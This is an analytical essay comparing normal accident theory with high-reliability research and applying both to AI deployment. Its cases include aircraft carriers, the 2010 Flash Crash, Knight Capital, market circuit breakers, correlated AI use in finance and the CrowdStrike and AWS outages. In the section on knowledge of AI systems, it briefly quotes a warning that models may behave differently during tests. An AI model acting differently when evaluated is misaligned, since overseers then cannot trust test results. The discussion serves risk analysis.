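The best evidence that these habits matter comes from ships whose crews had not yet acquired them. The first crew of one new carrier could not position aircraft on the deck effectively, partly because their planning model was set at right angles to the real deck. On another ship, the Navy cut two weeks of training to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The crew succeeded, but the researchers saw visibly higher risks to people and equipment. The ship's design had not changed, so the difference came from the organisation. The researchers based their judgment of the risks on observation, not on a count of accidents.

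Another weakness of the method is that the Berkeley group looked only at operations that had succeeded, the reverse of the problem Perrow finds in accident investigations. Some of the admired habits may be just as common in organisations that have disasters. The group also published in a Navy journal, thanked the Navy as its host, and argued against cutting time at sea.

The retrospective chapter in *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the units studied were parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily represent them. Besides running flight operations, a carrier has to navigate, store weapons and feed about six thousand people. The chapter also tells of an inspecting officer who asked about a step in a gun drill. Nobody could explain it until a First World War veteran recognised it as a man holding horses that were no longer there. Reliable organisations probably have obsolete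 steps too, and an imitator cannot easily tell them from the ones that prevent accidents.

### The five principles

In the 1990s the school turned from the structure of these organisations to what their members notice. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) argue in *Organizing for High Reliability* that reliable performance has to be constantly renewed through a shared alertness they call collective mindfulness. They divide it into five principles, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich later summarised for AI researchers. The examples below come from the carriers.

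| Principle | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every error and near miss, and distrust a long quiet spell | Flight manuals turn past errors into limits that crews must not cross |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for several explanations, from people with different backgrounds | Young officers bring new ideas, old chiefs defend proven ways, and both re-examine standard procedures |
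| Sensitivity to operations | Keep some people aware of the state of the whole system | Listeners on several radio nets react at once to anything outside the routine |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise surprises and improvised responses | If the combat centre fails, people elsewhere in the battle group can take over each of its tasks |
| Underspecified structures | Let whoever has the relevant expertise decide | A junior sailor halts flight operations |

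Later lists usually call the fifth principle deference to expertise. The second principle might have helped most at Three Mile Island, where the crew held on to a wrong explanation.

The carriers did not fully follow the first principle. When somebody caught a wrong engine setting in time, the Navy treated it as not reportable and kept no record. Records of these near misses could have shown how often only the last check worked.

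### The rival prediction

High-reliability researchers predict that a system's structure creates the hazard, but the organisation running it determines whether that hazard leads to an accident. Their principles help people detect, diagnose and act on a failure before it spreads. If two plants have the same design, the better-run one should therefore have fewer accidents, and even a complex, tightly coupled system could operate for decades without a catastrophe.

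Perrow can accept most of this, since he denies only that care can prevent every accident forever. In a forecast, both sides can agree that organisation lowers *p*, the yearly chance of an accident. They still disagree about how much and for how long.

How long a plant maintains its standards may matter more than how high they are. Suppose a well-run plant has a one in ten thousand chance of an accident each year, or about 0.3% over thirty years. If its standards lapse for three of those years and the annual chance rises to one in a hundred, the total rises to about 3.2%, nearly all of it from the lapse. An average grade for the plant's management would not show this.

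Lapses can also be sudden. In 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* struck a Japanese fisheries training ship, killing nine people. According to a newsletter from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), the boat's culture went from high to low reliability within hours, and the sonar operator and the flight control technician did not question what their commander was doing, although their job descriptions required it.

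### Were the systems dangerous in Perrow's sense?

Dulac and colleagues reply that the Berkeley group studied the wrong systems. They argue that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are loosely coupled because designers and managers loosened them on purpose, so the good safety records of these systems support Perrow.

They make the case in most detail for air traffic control. Its designers divided the sky into sectors and flight phases that barely interact, limited handovers between them, and reserved separate airspace for different kinds of flight. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. Rochlin and colleagues agree on this point, and note that the rule of five miles between aircraft is deliberately conservative. An aircraft flying 60 knots faster than the one ahead needs five minutes to close a gap of five nautical miles, which gives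 a controller time to notice and act. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 450 knots each would close it in twenty seconds, so aircraft also need separate altitudes and routes.

An aircraft carrier is harder to classify. Rochlin and colleagues present it as a case of tight coupling and severe time pressure, and a single landing does leave only seconds to act. But in peacetime the ship can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues also observe that junior sailors may stop a landing but not order one. This works because an aircraft that does not land can safely go round again, which gives the crew more time. The authority to halt is much less useful in a system with no safe state to halt in, such as a chemical reaction that runs at its own pace.

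The power grid, the third of the original cases, fits their reply less well. Generators have to match demand from second to second, and operators cannot put off a city's consumption for ten minutes the way air traffic controllers can put off a plane's landing.

Calling a system loosely coupled once its safety record is known risks circular reasoning. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes Perrow, who feared that he had partly inferred coupling and complexity from the number of accidents. If air traffic control had few, he assumed it "must" be loosely coupled, then looked for evidence of that. Leveson and colleagues propose judging each system by its engineered design features instead of its industry. Sector boundaries and separation rules are such features, and anyone could have inspected them before looking at the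 accident record.

Dulac and colleagues quote La Porte and Consolini, who wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." If so, the systems were not interactively complex, and the method for keeping them safe may not carry over to systems that are less well understood. They contrast these systems with the Space Shuttle, which had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it and flew with over 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems with them. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off its fuel tank and still did not fully understand why.

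Rochlin and colleagues had found that nobody on a carrier knew every task. This can be true alongside La Porte and Consolini's findings, though the two seem to conflict. Each specialist knew how the machinery behaved, but no single person knew how thousands of jobs fitted together. Constant talk and cross-training can make up for that gap because somebody on board has the knowledge that others lack. If nobody understands how the machinery behaves, there is no such person to learn from.

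Organisations also differ in their priorities. A peacetime carrier exists largely to train, so it loses little by waiting for better weather, whereas most organisations exist to produce something. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA managers said that safety came first, but the agency gave its Shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a launch milestone for the space station. Dulac and colleagues add that even a Navy ship changes under combat stress, and cite the *Vincennes*, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner, and the grounding of the *Enterprise*. But the *Enterprise* ran aground off San Diego, not in combat. Rochlin and colleagues suspect that the cause was partly a difficult exercise that combined two normally separate ones. That would weaken the high-reliability school's case more than combat stress would, because any organisation can overload its own schedule.

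Local initiative also has risks in complex systems. Before a car ferry sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, the people who designed the ship, planned the harbour, managed the cargo and scheduled the traffic each made decisions without knowing how these affected the others. Each decision could look reasonable to the person who made it. Dulac and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, and that an organisation can still have an accident when everyone reliably does their own job.

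Finally, they criticise the test Roberts suggested for whether an organisation is highly reliable, which asks how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. An organisation passes if the answer is in the tens of thousands. They object that most hazardous operations could conceivably fail at any second, and so would pass within a day. An AI agent that took one action a second, any of which could wipe a company's records, would pass after one eight-hour shift without doing so.

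The threshold is also too low for the operations it was meant to describe. At the 95% confidence level, an organisation that has avoided catastrophe 30,000 times could still have a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe each time. A typical carrier deployment involves eight to ten thousand landings, so that rate would mean roughly one disaster per deployment. Accidents per landing, or per hour, would be a better measure.

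### Nuclear weapons, reactors and hospitals

A fairer comparison of the two schools needs a system that both regard as complex and tightly coupled. Sagan compared them using American nuclear weapons and favoured normal accident theory, but the record does not settle the question. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues note that the near misses Sagan describes could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether each near miss was stopped by a barrier designed for that kind of failure, which would support the high-reliability school, or by a lucky coincidence, which would support Perrow.

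Nuclear reactors are another test case, because Perrow classed them as highly complex and tightly coupled. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each firm inspect the others' plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), by a member of the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry safer and more profitable over nearly five decades. If he is right, organisation lowered the risk even though the reactors remained complex and tightly coupled. But regulators, equipment and operating experience changed over the same years, and he gives no figures that would separate their effects from the institute's.

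Hospitals have adopted high-reliability ideas quickly and widely, so they should be the best test of them outside the military. *Caveats for high reliability in healthcare*, a 2018 paper that Roberts co-wrote, found gaps between the research and how hospitals apply it. It predicts that groups of hospitals and clinics that achieve high reliability will work very differently from the classic cases. It also identifies where such a system begins and ends as a question for researchers to settle. An aircraft carrier has a clear boundary and a crew under one command, whereas a patient may go from a family doctor to a specialist to a pharmacy, then take the tablets at home unsupervised.

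That paper applies existing research to trends in health care and does not measure harm to patients. Harm is difficult to measure because the first principle encourages staff to report more, so, as with AI incident databases, reports can rise while errors fall. A hospital that starts a programme after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next whatever it does, which can make the programme look more effective than it is. Evaluators would need outcomes that staff cannot easily overlook, such as deaths after routine surgery, and similar hospitals without the programme for comparison. Until they have both, the hospital evidence is stronger on how hard the principles are to transfer than on how many accidents they prevent.

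### Dietterich's rule for AI

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, notes that every AI system is deployed by a human organisation. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. He concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable.

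Dietterich's example is face recognition. South Wales Police scanned crowds at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alarms were wrong. The police could still use it safely by checking each alarm. The average event produced 179 alarms, which would take six hours to check at two minutes each, and a few officers could share that work. Dietterich does not know the force's procedures, but he thinks careful checks could make the system highly reliable.

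Dietterich then considers putting the same technology in American police officers' body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check an alarm and no colleagues to ask. He cannot imagine an organisation in which an officer in a gunfight could handle a false match properly. The software and its error rate could be the same in both settings. Only the time and help available would differ, which is close to Perrow's idea of slack.

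The rule is useful because it focuses on the deployment rather than the product. It is hard to apply because there is no agreed test for high reliability, and almost every organisation would meet Roberts's criterion. It also treats reliability as something an organisation either can or cannot achieve, but the *Greeneville* case suggests that an organisation can lose it within a day. Dietterich's closing sentence extends the rule to AI technology in general, which would prevent unreliable organisations from using even a spelling checker. The rule makes more sense if it applies only where the potential harm is great.

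Dietterich also wants AI to help organisations become reliable. He thinks systems should combine diverse models, watch for anomalies in their own behaviour and that of their human colleagues, and send each problem to the person best able to solve it. He would let a system stop operations if it detected overconfidence or fading attention in the team.

This last proposal gives software the junior sailor's authority to stop work, and it too requires that stopping be safe. The monitor would also have to be right fairly often. If it were as accurate as the South Wales system, it would stop work unnecessarily ten times for every time it was right, and the staff would soon try to turn it off.

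The *Vincennes* comes closest to a test of his rule. The cruiser carried Aegis, an automated defence system, when it shot down the airliner, killing everyone on board. Dietterich cites Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, which reports that the Navy then adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers. This shows that an organisation can recognise that it was not ready for its automation, though the Navy did so only after the shootdown.

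### Four conditions, applied to AI

The field studies and the replies to them suggest that four conditions helped the classic organisations stay safe: stable technology, an almost complete understanding of it, frequent feedback, and putting safety before output. Organisations that use AI can sometimes meet these conditions, but the companies that develop the most advanced models have a much harder time doing so.

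**Stable technology.** Aircraft carrier crews recorded radar data in grease pencil and changed a procedure only after some unit had shown that the new one was better. Dulac and colleagues count only a few major changes to carriers in nearly 75 years. Because the equipment changed so little, each new crew could learn what the last one knew. AI systems often change much faster. Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs, told a conference in Singapore that the technology "is moving far too fast for traditional methods of governance", according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. A factory that runs its own copy of a model can keep the same version for years, but a firm that rents access has to switch when the supplier retires the old version. Developers have to keep changing their models because their business is selling new ones.

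**Nearly full knowledge.** At the same conference, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution called the evidence from AI testing "thin." She warned that benchmarks do not always predict how a system will behave in real use, and that models may behave differently during a test. The carriers did not have this problem, because an arresting engine does not behave differently during an inspection. Users can learn more about how a model will behave by giving it one narrow job and checking it on their own data, but developers of general-purpose models cannot list all the jobs people will find for those models.

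Rochlin and colleagues describe the working ship as the only reliable manual for carrier crews, who learned on the job rather than from tests before launch. This supports Tabassi's remedy of monitoring AI systems after release and reporting incidents. But the crews learned under close supervision and increased the number of aircraft on deck over many weeks. An AI release that reaches millions of people at once has no such training period.

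**Frequent feedback.** On a busy day a carrier's crew sets the engines 600 to 1,000 times and sees the result of each landing within seconds. Some uses of AI give similarly quick feedback. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a fault can run the software and see whether the fault has gone, but a bank that uses a model to refuse loans may never learn which of the rejected customers would have repaid. AI developers get a lot of feedback about common, visible mistakes and almost none about rare, severe ones. More deployments help to meet this condition, although an organisation can get feedback every minute and still lose the most useful part, as the carriers did when near misses went unrecorded.

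**Safety above output.** David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models, left the company and described a "broken" culture there. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that the company moves quickly from one launch to the next without the care he thinks it needs. He contrasts it with nuclear plants and busy airports, which have layers of redundancy and plan slowly. This is one former employee's account, but his job was where a conflict between launches and safety would be most visible, and the pressure he describes resembles NASA's.

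Users may find this condition easier to meet, because AI is usually not their product and they can postpone it. Many are poorly prepared in other ways. Lewis Silkin's *The Leadership Challenge In AI Transformation* (2026) reports research by the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, in which about 45% of organisations used AI in an experimental or ad hoc way. Of these, 42% were in the lowest category of readiness, which would be almost a fifth of all the organisations. The CIPD looked at governance, innovation culture and workforce planning but not accident prevention, and many of these organisations presumably use AI for work in which nobody could get hurt. The figures would be much more worrying for chemical plants than for marketing departments.

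Rivalry makes the fourth condition hard for developers to meet, and the nuclear institute addressed a similar problem. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, since a disaster at one would discredit them all. American public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, the year of Three Mile Island, so one company's accident hurt the whole industry. That gave reactor owners a reason to inspect each other, and AI companies may have the same reason.

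Differences between nuclear power and AI weaken the comparison. Nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms, and power plants are harder to hide than files. Reactor owners could lend each other engineers, whereas AI firms guard their key staff and methods. The *Los Angeles Times* article argues that self-regulation works when companies fear that a government will otherwise impose stricter rules, and that this threat is no longer credible in AI. It also warns that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. The nuclear inspectors knew what to look for because they ran reactors of the same kind themselves.

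## Case reports from automated trading

In financial markets, machines have interacted for decades, faster than people can follow, and they leave detailed records. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators investigating the US market crash of 6 May 2010 studied millisecond-by-millisecond data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities. Analysts can therefore reconstruct trading accidents in much more detail than most AI accidents.

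Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, report that machine learning is becoming more common in automated trading, but that most programs still follow instructions people wrote. Automated trading therefore shows what can happen when fast, fairly simple programs react to one another.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour, most of it in under five minutes, and then regained nearly all of it. The fall began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. The futures trade on CME Group's Chicago exchange, while the companies' shares trade on exchanges in and around New York. Arbitrage programs buy in one market and sell in the other whenever prices diverge, so a fall in futures reaches shares within milliseconds.

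The CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, using a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts using both people and programs.

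High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each resale counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

Meanwhile, buyers were disappearing. Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, told a Senate committee that the price then dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. Those contracts were worth only about $60 million.

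At 28 seconds after 2.45 p.m., CME's computers automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, which restored slack. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, prices rose, even though the fund's program continued selling until about 2.51 p.m. This suggests that the pause worked by giving buyers time to return.

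Shares took longer to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in fast-moving shares, but other exchanges did not have to do the same, so orders went to them. Its public price data also lagged by more than 20 seconds on average for some shares. Trading firms' programs compare this public feed with a faster private one, and many stopped trading when the two differed. A few shares traded at a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

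| Part | Purpose | Effect on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's selling program | Spread a large sale across the market | Sold faster as resales raised the volume |
| High-speed trading programs | Earn small margins while holding little | Passed contracts around and added to the volume |
| Arbitrage programs | Keep futures and share prices in line | Carried the fall from Chicago to New York |
| Data checks at trading firms | Avoid trading on wrong prices | Withdrew buyers when the public feed lagged |
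| The NYSE's slow mode | Give traders time to respond | Sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers |
| The five-second pause | Let buyers return | Ended the fall in futures |

The Flash Crash is best classified as a system accident, because the damage came from the interaction of parts that, apart from the delayed data feed and some overloaded computers, worked much as their designers intended. Min and Borch classify it the same way. They cite a study of the futures trading by Kirilenko and colleagues, which found that the high-speed firms did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. *From latent risk to market collapse* combines normal accident theory with a model in which accidents happen when holes in several layers of defence line up, and it also looks for the cause in the alignment of weaknesses.

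There are two reasons for doubt. A program that sells regardless of price is arguably a badly designed component. And CME had built its pause because it expected falling prices to trigger further sales, so designers had foreseen part of the accident's path, at least within the futures market. But they had apparently not foreseen how the futures, the NYSE's slow mode and the firms' data checks would affect one another.

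Investigators still disagree about which interactions mattered most. The CFTC and SEC concluded that the pauses triggered by data checks did not play a dominant role, but later researchers cited by Min and Borch argue that the data problem was critical. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. This disagreement among experts, years later and with nearly complete records, fits Perrow's idea of an accident that its operators could not understand as it unfolded.

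### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a major American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes the failure in Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

The router still contained an old function that Knight no longer used, which relied on a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* (2013) reports that Knight moved the counter code in 2005, which made the function defective. According to Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, nobody retested it.

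In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for an NYSE programme for small investors' orders. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and no colleague checked. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the server without the new code and started the old function, which had no working counter to stop it.

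Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function there as well. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. That is nearly 1,500 orders a second. Courthouse News reports that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and was left with an unintended net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks.

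This was mainly a component failure accident. Anyone who knew that one server had the wrong code could have predicted runaway orders, and ordinary precautions could have prevented them. SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards on its access to the market and had not properly reviewed its controls. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), a reposted news report, cites the regulator's finding that the firm ignored dozens of error messages before the orders began. Min and Borch note that Perrow refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident because he blamed wrongdoing by financiers. He would probably have judged Knight's neglect similarly.

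The staff's mistaken repair does resemble a system accident. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, they acted on a wrong diagnosis and removed something that was protecting them. Complexity thus made a component failure worse, and tight coupling made it expensive, since roughly 90,000 more orders went out with each minute of confusion. Cancelling trades had provided some slack after the Flash Crash, but exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Knight had to sell most of what it had bought, and a competitor soon acquired the firm.

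Someone trying to forecast Knight's accident could have found the faulty server, or the missing limit on orders, by inspecting that one firm, but inspecting every firm separately before the Flash Crash would have turned up mostly sensible precautions.

### What a trading firm can prevent

Min and Borch apply normal accident theory and high-reliability research to trading. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. They also studied Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades mainly with machine learning, through 23 interviews, three visits and 324 pages of internal documents.

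In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that Tyler used to monitor its trading. The network company had laid them far apart so that a single accident was unlikely to cut both. The beta-factor model covers shared causes of failure like this anchor.

The lost connection did not affect Tyler's trading program, because it ran on a server beside the exchange's computers near Chicago. The staff could still monitor it through a slower system supplied by the exchange, but they decided this was not good enough and used their kill switch to stop the firm's trading. The connection was down for about twelve hours, after which they checked every order and reviewed their own response. In 2018, Tyler hired a law firm to simulate a market disaster followed by a regulator's questions, and then tightened some of its monitoring.

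Min and Borch see all five high-reliability principles in Tyler's response to the cut cables. They also found that the firms they interviewed routinely tested strategies on past data, expanded them gradually and installed kill switches. These practices could have stopped an accident like Knight's, but the speed of automated trading limits what people can do. Tyler took almost 30 minutes to press its kill switch, and in that time a router malfunctioning like Knight's would have sent about 2.7 million orders. Min and Borch expect that Tyler would have responded faster to a fault in trading itself, but they conclude that human procedures need automatic controls as a backup.

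Tyler is a single, unusually careful firm that waived anonymity, perhaps because it wanted to be seen as a leader in safe trading. Min and Borch cross-checked its staff's accounts against documents and their own observations. Their study shows that Tyler's safety practices are feasible, but it does not compare losses at firms with and without them.

The most important finding in these case reports is that caution inside firms can make the market less stable. A firm that stops trading when its data look wrong protects itself, and it can halt as safely as an aircraft carrier's flight deck. But when many firms stop together, the remaining sellers cannot find buyers, and a market in which most firms halt at once is already in a crisis.

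Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, create the same problem. Suppose investors have placed them at $99, $98 and $97, and the price slips from $100 to $99. If each sale lowers the price by 80 cents, the first takes it to $98.20 and no other order is triggered. If each sale lowers it by $1.20, all three orders are triggered and the price falls to $95.40. The selling continues as long as each sale moves the price further than the distance to the next order. When there are fewer buyers, each sale moves the price further, so orders that were harmless in the morning can cause a collapse in the afternoon. Nobody can work out the danger in advance because stop-loss orders stay hidden until they are triggered.

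Min and Borch therefore want rules for the market as well as for firms. Some of these would apply to market makers, firms that receive benefits from an exchange for standing ready to buy and sell. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required those trading derivatives to be present for only half of a normal day. The agreement at CME's Amsterdam market excused them during extreme volatility, when they would be needed most. Stricter duties would keep more buyers available, but a firm that can no longer track its own trades needs to be free to stop. Min and Borch accept that regulators would have to balance these two needs. They also suggest limiting the use of borrowed money.

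### Trading halts

A trading halt, or circuit breaker, adds slack by slowing the spread of a price fall, so that people or programs can work out what is happening and bring in buyers. The five-second pause during the 2010 flash crash was long compared with the microseconds in which trading programs react, but it left people little time to investigate.

The effect of a trading halt depends on how much of the market it covers. The NYSE's slow mode applied to only one exchange, and a 2010 Euromoney commentary argued that it had probably sped up the fall by diverting orders. The official report later concluded that the slow mode was not a dominant cause. CME Group (2010) called for uniform price limits and brief pauses across all markets. This proposal follows from the diversion of orders, but it also reflected well on CME, whose own pause had worked.

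American regulators strengthened the halts after the crash. The old market-wide rule did not take effect on 6 May because prices fell by less than the required 10%. Under the new rule, trading stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% and again after 13%, and ends for the day after 20%. Individual shares have their own five-minute pauses.

Trading halts have had mixed results since then. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the 7% limit stopped trading on four days, and the market did not fall 13% on any of them. On 24 August 2015, the pauses for individual securities took effect 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. These pauses slowed individual prices but also created new interactions between them. Trading stopped in many funds while the shares they held kept trading, so arbitrage programs could not keep the prices of the funds in line with those of the shares.

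Trading halts can speed up selling, because someone who wants to sell today and sees the market approaching a limit has a reason to sell before trading stops. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical 1994 article in the *Journal of Finance* that it can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. Trading paused for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and ended for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, that time after about a quarter of an hour of actual trading. On both days, the fall reached 7% within minutes of the end of the pause. Regulators then suspended the rule. This fits the magnet effect, which predicts selling before the final limit, but the rule was in force for only four days and Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons.

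The comparison with the United States suggests that the distance between limits matters. After the 7% halt, the American market could fall another six percentage points before the next halt, while the Chinese market could fall only two more after its first halt before closing. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few days in each market, and differences between the two countries' investors could also explain the result.

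Halts also do not remove the structure that makes markets prone to crashes. Min and Borch cite estimates, based mostly on data from before the new rules, that about 14 small flash crashes happened in an average US trading day. That would be roughly 3,500 a year, nearly all harmless to the wider economy. In October 2014, the price of US government bonds rose sharply for six minutes and fell back over the next six, for no apparent reason. So the structure seems to predict frequent small disturbances better than it predicts which one will spread.

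### Many firms using the same AI models

The Flash Crash involved many different programs reacting to the same prices. Regulators now worry that firms will use the same AI models, which could make their reactions more alike. This can also happen with ordinary statistical models. In August 2007, many hedge funds with similar computer-driven portfolios lost heavily within days, apparently because one large fund sold its holdings and pushed down the prices of what the others held.

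Learned models could also make such an episode harder to diagnose. Borch draws on 213 interviews to compare rules that people write with rules that machine-learning systems produce. He finds that people lack insight into how and why some of these systems produce their rules, and that the risk is greatest when market conditions change dramatically, as they do in a crash.

In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, listed reliance on outside suppliers and correlation between firms' trades among the main dangers of AI. Its October 2025 report, summarised in a press release (Financial Stability Board, 2025), includes a case study of firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers and covers how easily those suppliers could be replaced. Such dependence is close to Perrow's attribute of few substitutes.

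The evidence behind these warnings is limited. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) says the FSB report draws on a survey of member authorities, interviews, public information and industry outreach. Such sources can show that many firms buy from the same supplier, but not that their trades move together. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the report as saying that monitoring is at an "early stage" and that a lack of data makes correlations particularly hard to track.

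The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in April 2025, saying that firms relying on the same models could take similar positions and act alike under stress. The Bank has somewhat better figures, from a 2024 survey it ran with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, but only 2% of AI uses made decisions without any human involvement. The first figure suggests that a common-mode connection is forming, and the second that in 2024 people could still intervene before most models' decisions took effect. The second figure is probably out of date, because AI systems have since become much more capable of acting alone.

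Canada's bank supervisor and its financial consumer agency used the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 to illustrate the danger of depending on a few suppliers. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the cost of the outage at about $5.4 billion. The analogy is imperfect, because an AI model that gives all its users the same bad advice may be harder to notice than computers that stop working.

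In an August 2026 letter, Financial Stability Board chair Andrew Bailey warned particularly about the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk and asked financial institutions to make sure that critical suppliers could withstand and recover from failures (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also warned that borrowing, high share prices and optimism about AI could amplify a market fall. This could happen even if no firm traded with AI, because investors who have all borrowed to buy the same shares can be forced to sell them together.

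Better evidence would start with records of who uses which AI systems. A-Team Insight summarises the Financial Stability Board's advice that supervisors should record the share of AI systems that come from outside suppliers, keep registers of critical services and watch for common data or pre-trained models that could cause herding. According to elmerdata's blog essay *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, the board followed this advice in June 2026 with a document on sound practices.

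A register could show which models firms share, but supervisors would also need to know how those models behave in a falling market. *Global financial markets*, a review of research on risky technology written for the British government, called for national simulators of the financial system, comparable to those used for weather forecasting. A supervisor could use one to test fifty firms' models against the same sudden fall and count how many sell.

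## Case reports from cloud and software services

Cloud and software companies often publish detailed accounts of their serious failures. Their engineers now let AI agents change live systems, so researchers can compare failures with and without AI. Three questions help to classify each case: whether several failures interacted, whether anyone could have foreseen the interaction, and whether there was time to stop the accident. The first two separate system accidents from component failure accidents, and the third tests for tight coupling.

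### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software runs inside the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, to watch for attacks, and a fault there can crash the whole computer. New versions of the program go to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers may stay one or two versions behind. The company also sends out small files describing new attack techniques, and in 2024 these skipped the stages so that it could respond quickly to threats.

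In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of its security software that could read files listing 21 values to compare for one kind of attack, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never looked for it. Four files released in March and April did the same and worked. On 19 July, a new file required a specific 21st value. An automatic checker approved the file because it was designed to expect 21 values from the program. On customers' computers, the program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

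CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed. Staff had to repair each one by hand unless their IT department could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. It took about ten days for the number of online Windows computers running the software to return to roughly 99% of its usual level.

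Doan and Day reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (2024) that the 8.5 million computers affected by the outage were a tiny share of Windows devices. A forecaster who looked only at the number of devices would have expected little harm. The outage was so damaging because the affected computers were in places such as airports and all received the same file within 78 minutes.

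CrowdStrike blames a "confluence" of the mismatch, a missing safeguard in the program and a gap in its tests. That sounds like a system accident, but the tests and the checker failed for nearly the same reason, much as similar AI checkers miss the same errors. Reading past the end of a list is also an old programming mistake with a standard safeguard. Anyone could have foreseen that a bad file would go out one day, though nobody foresaw this exact combination. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, which limits the damage from such a mistake.

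### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a web address into the numerical addresses of machines.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company keeps DynamoDB's addresses up to date. One program writes plans that list the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply the plans, so the work continues if one copy fails. On the night of the outage, one copy was running unusually slowly. Another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was the latest, but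 the check was now out of date, and it wrote its old plan over the new one. The other copy then deleted that old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair.

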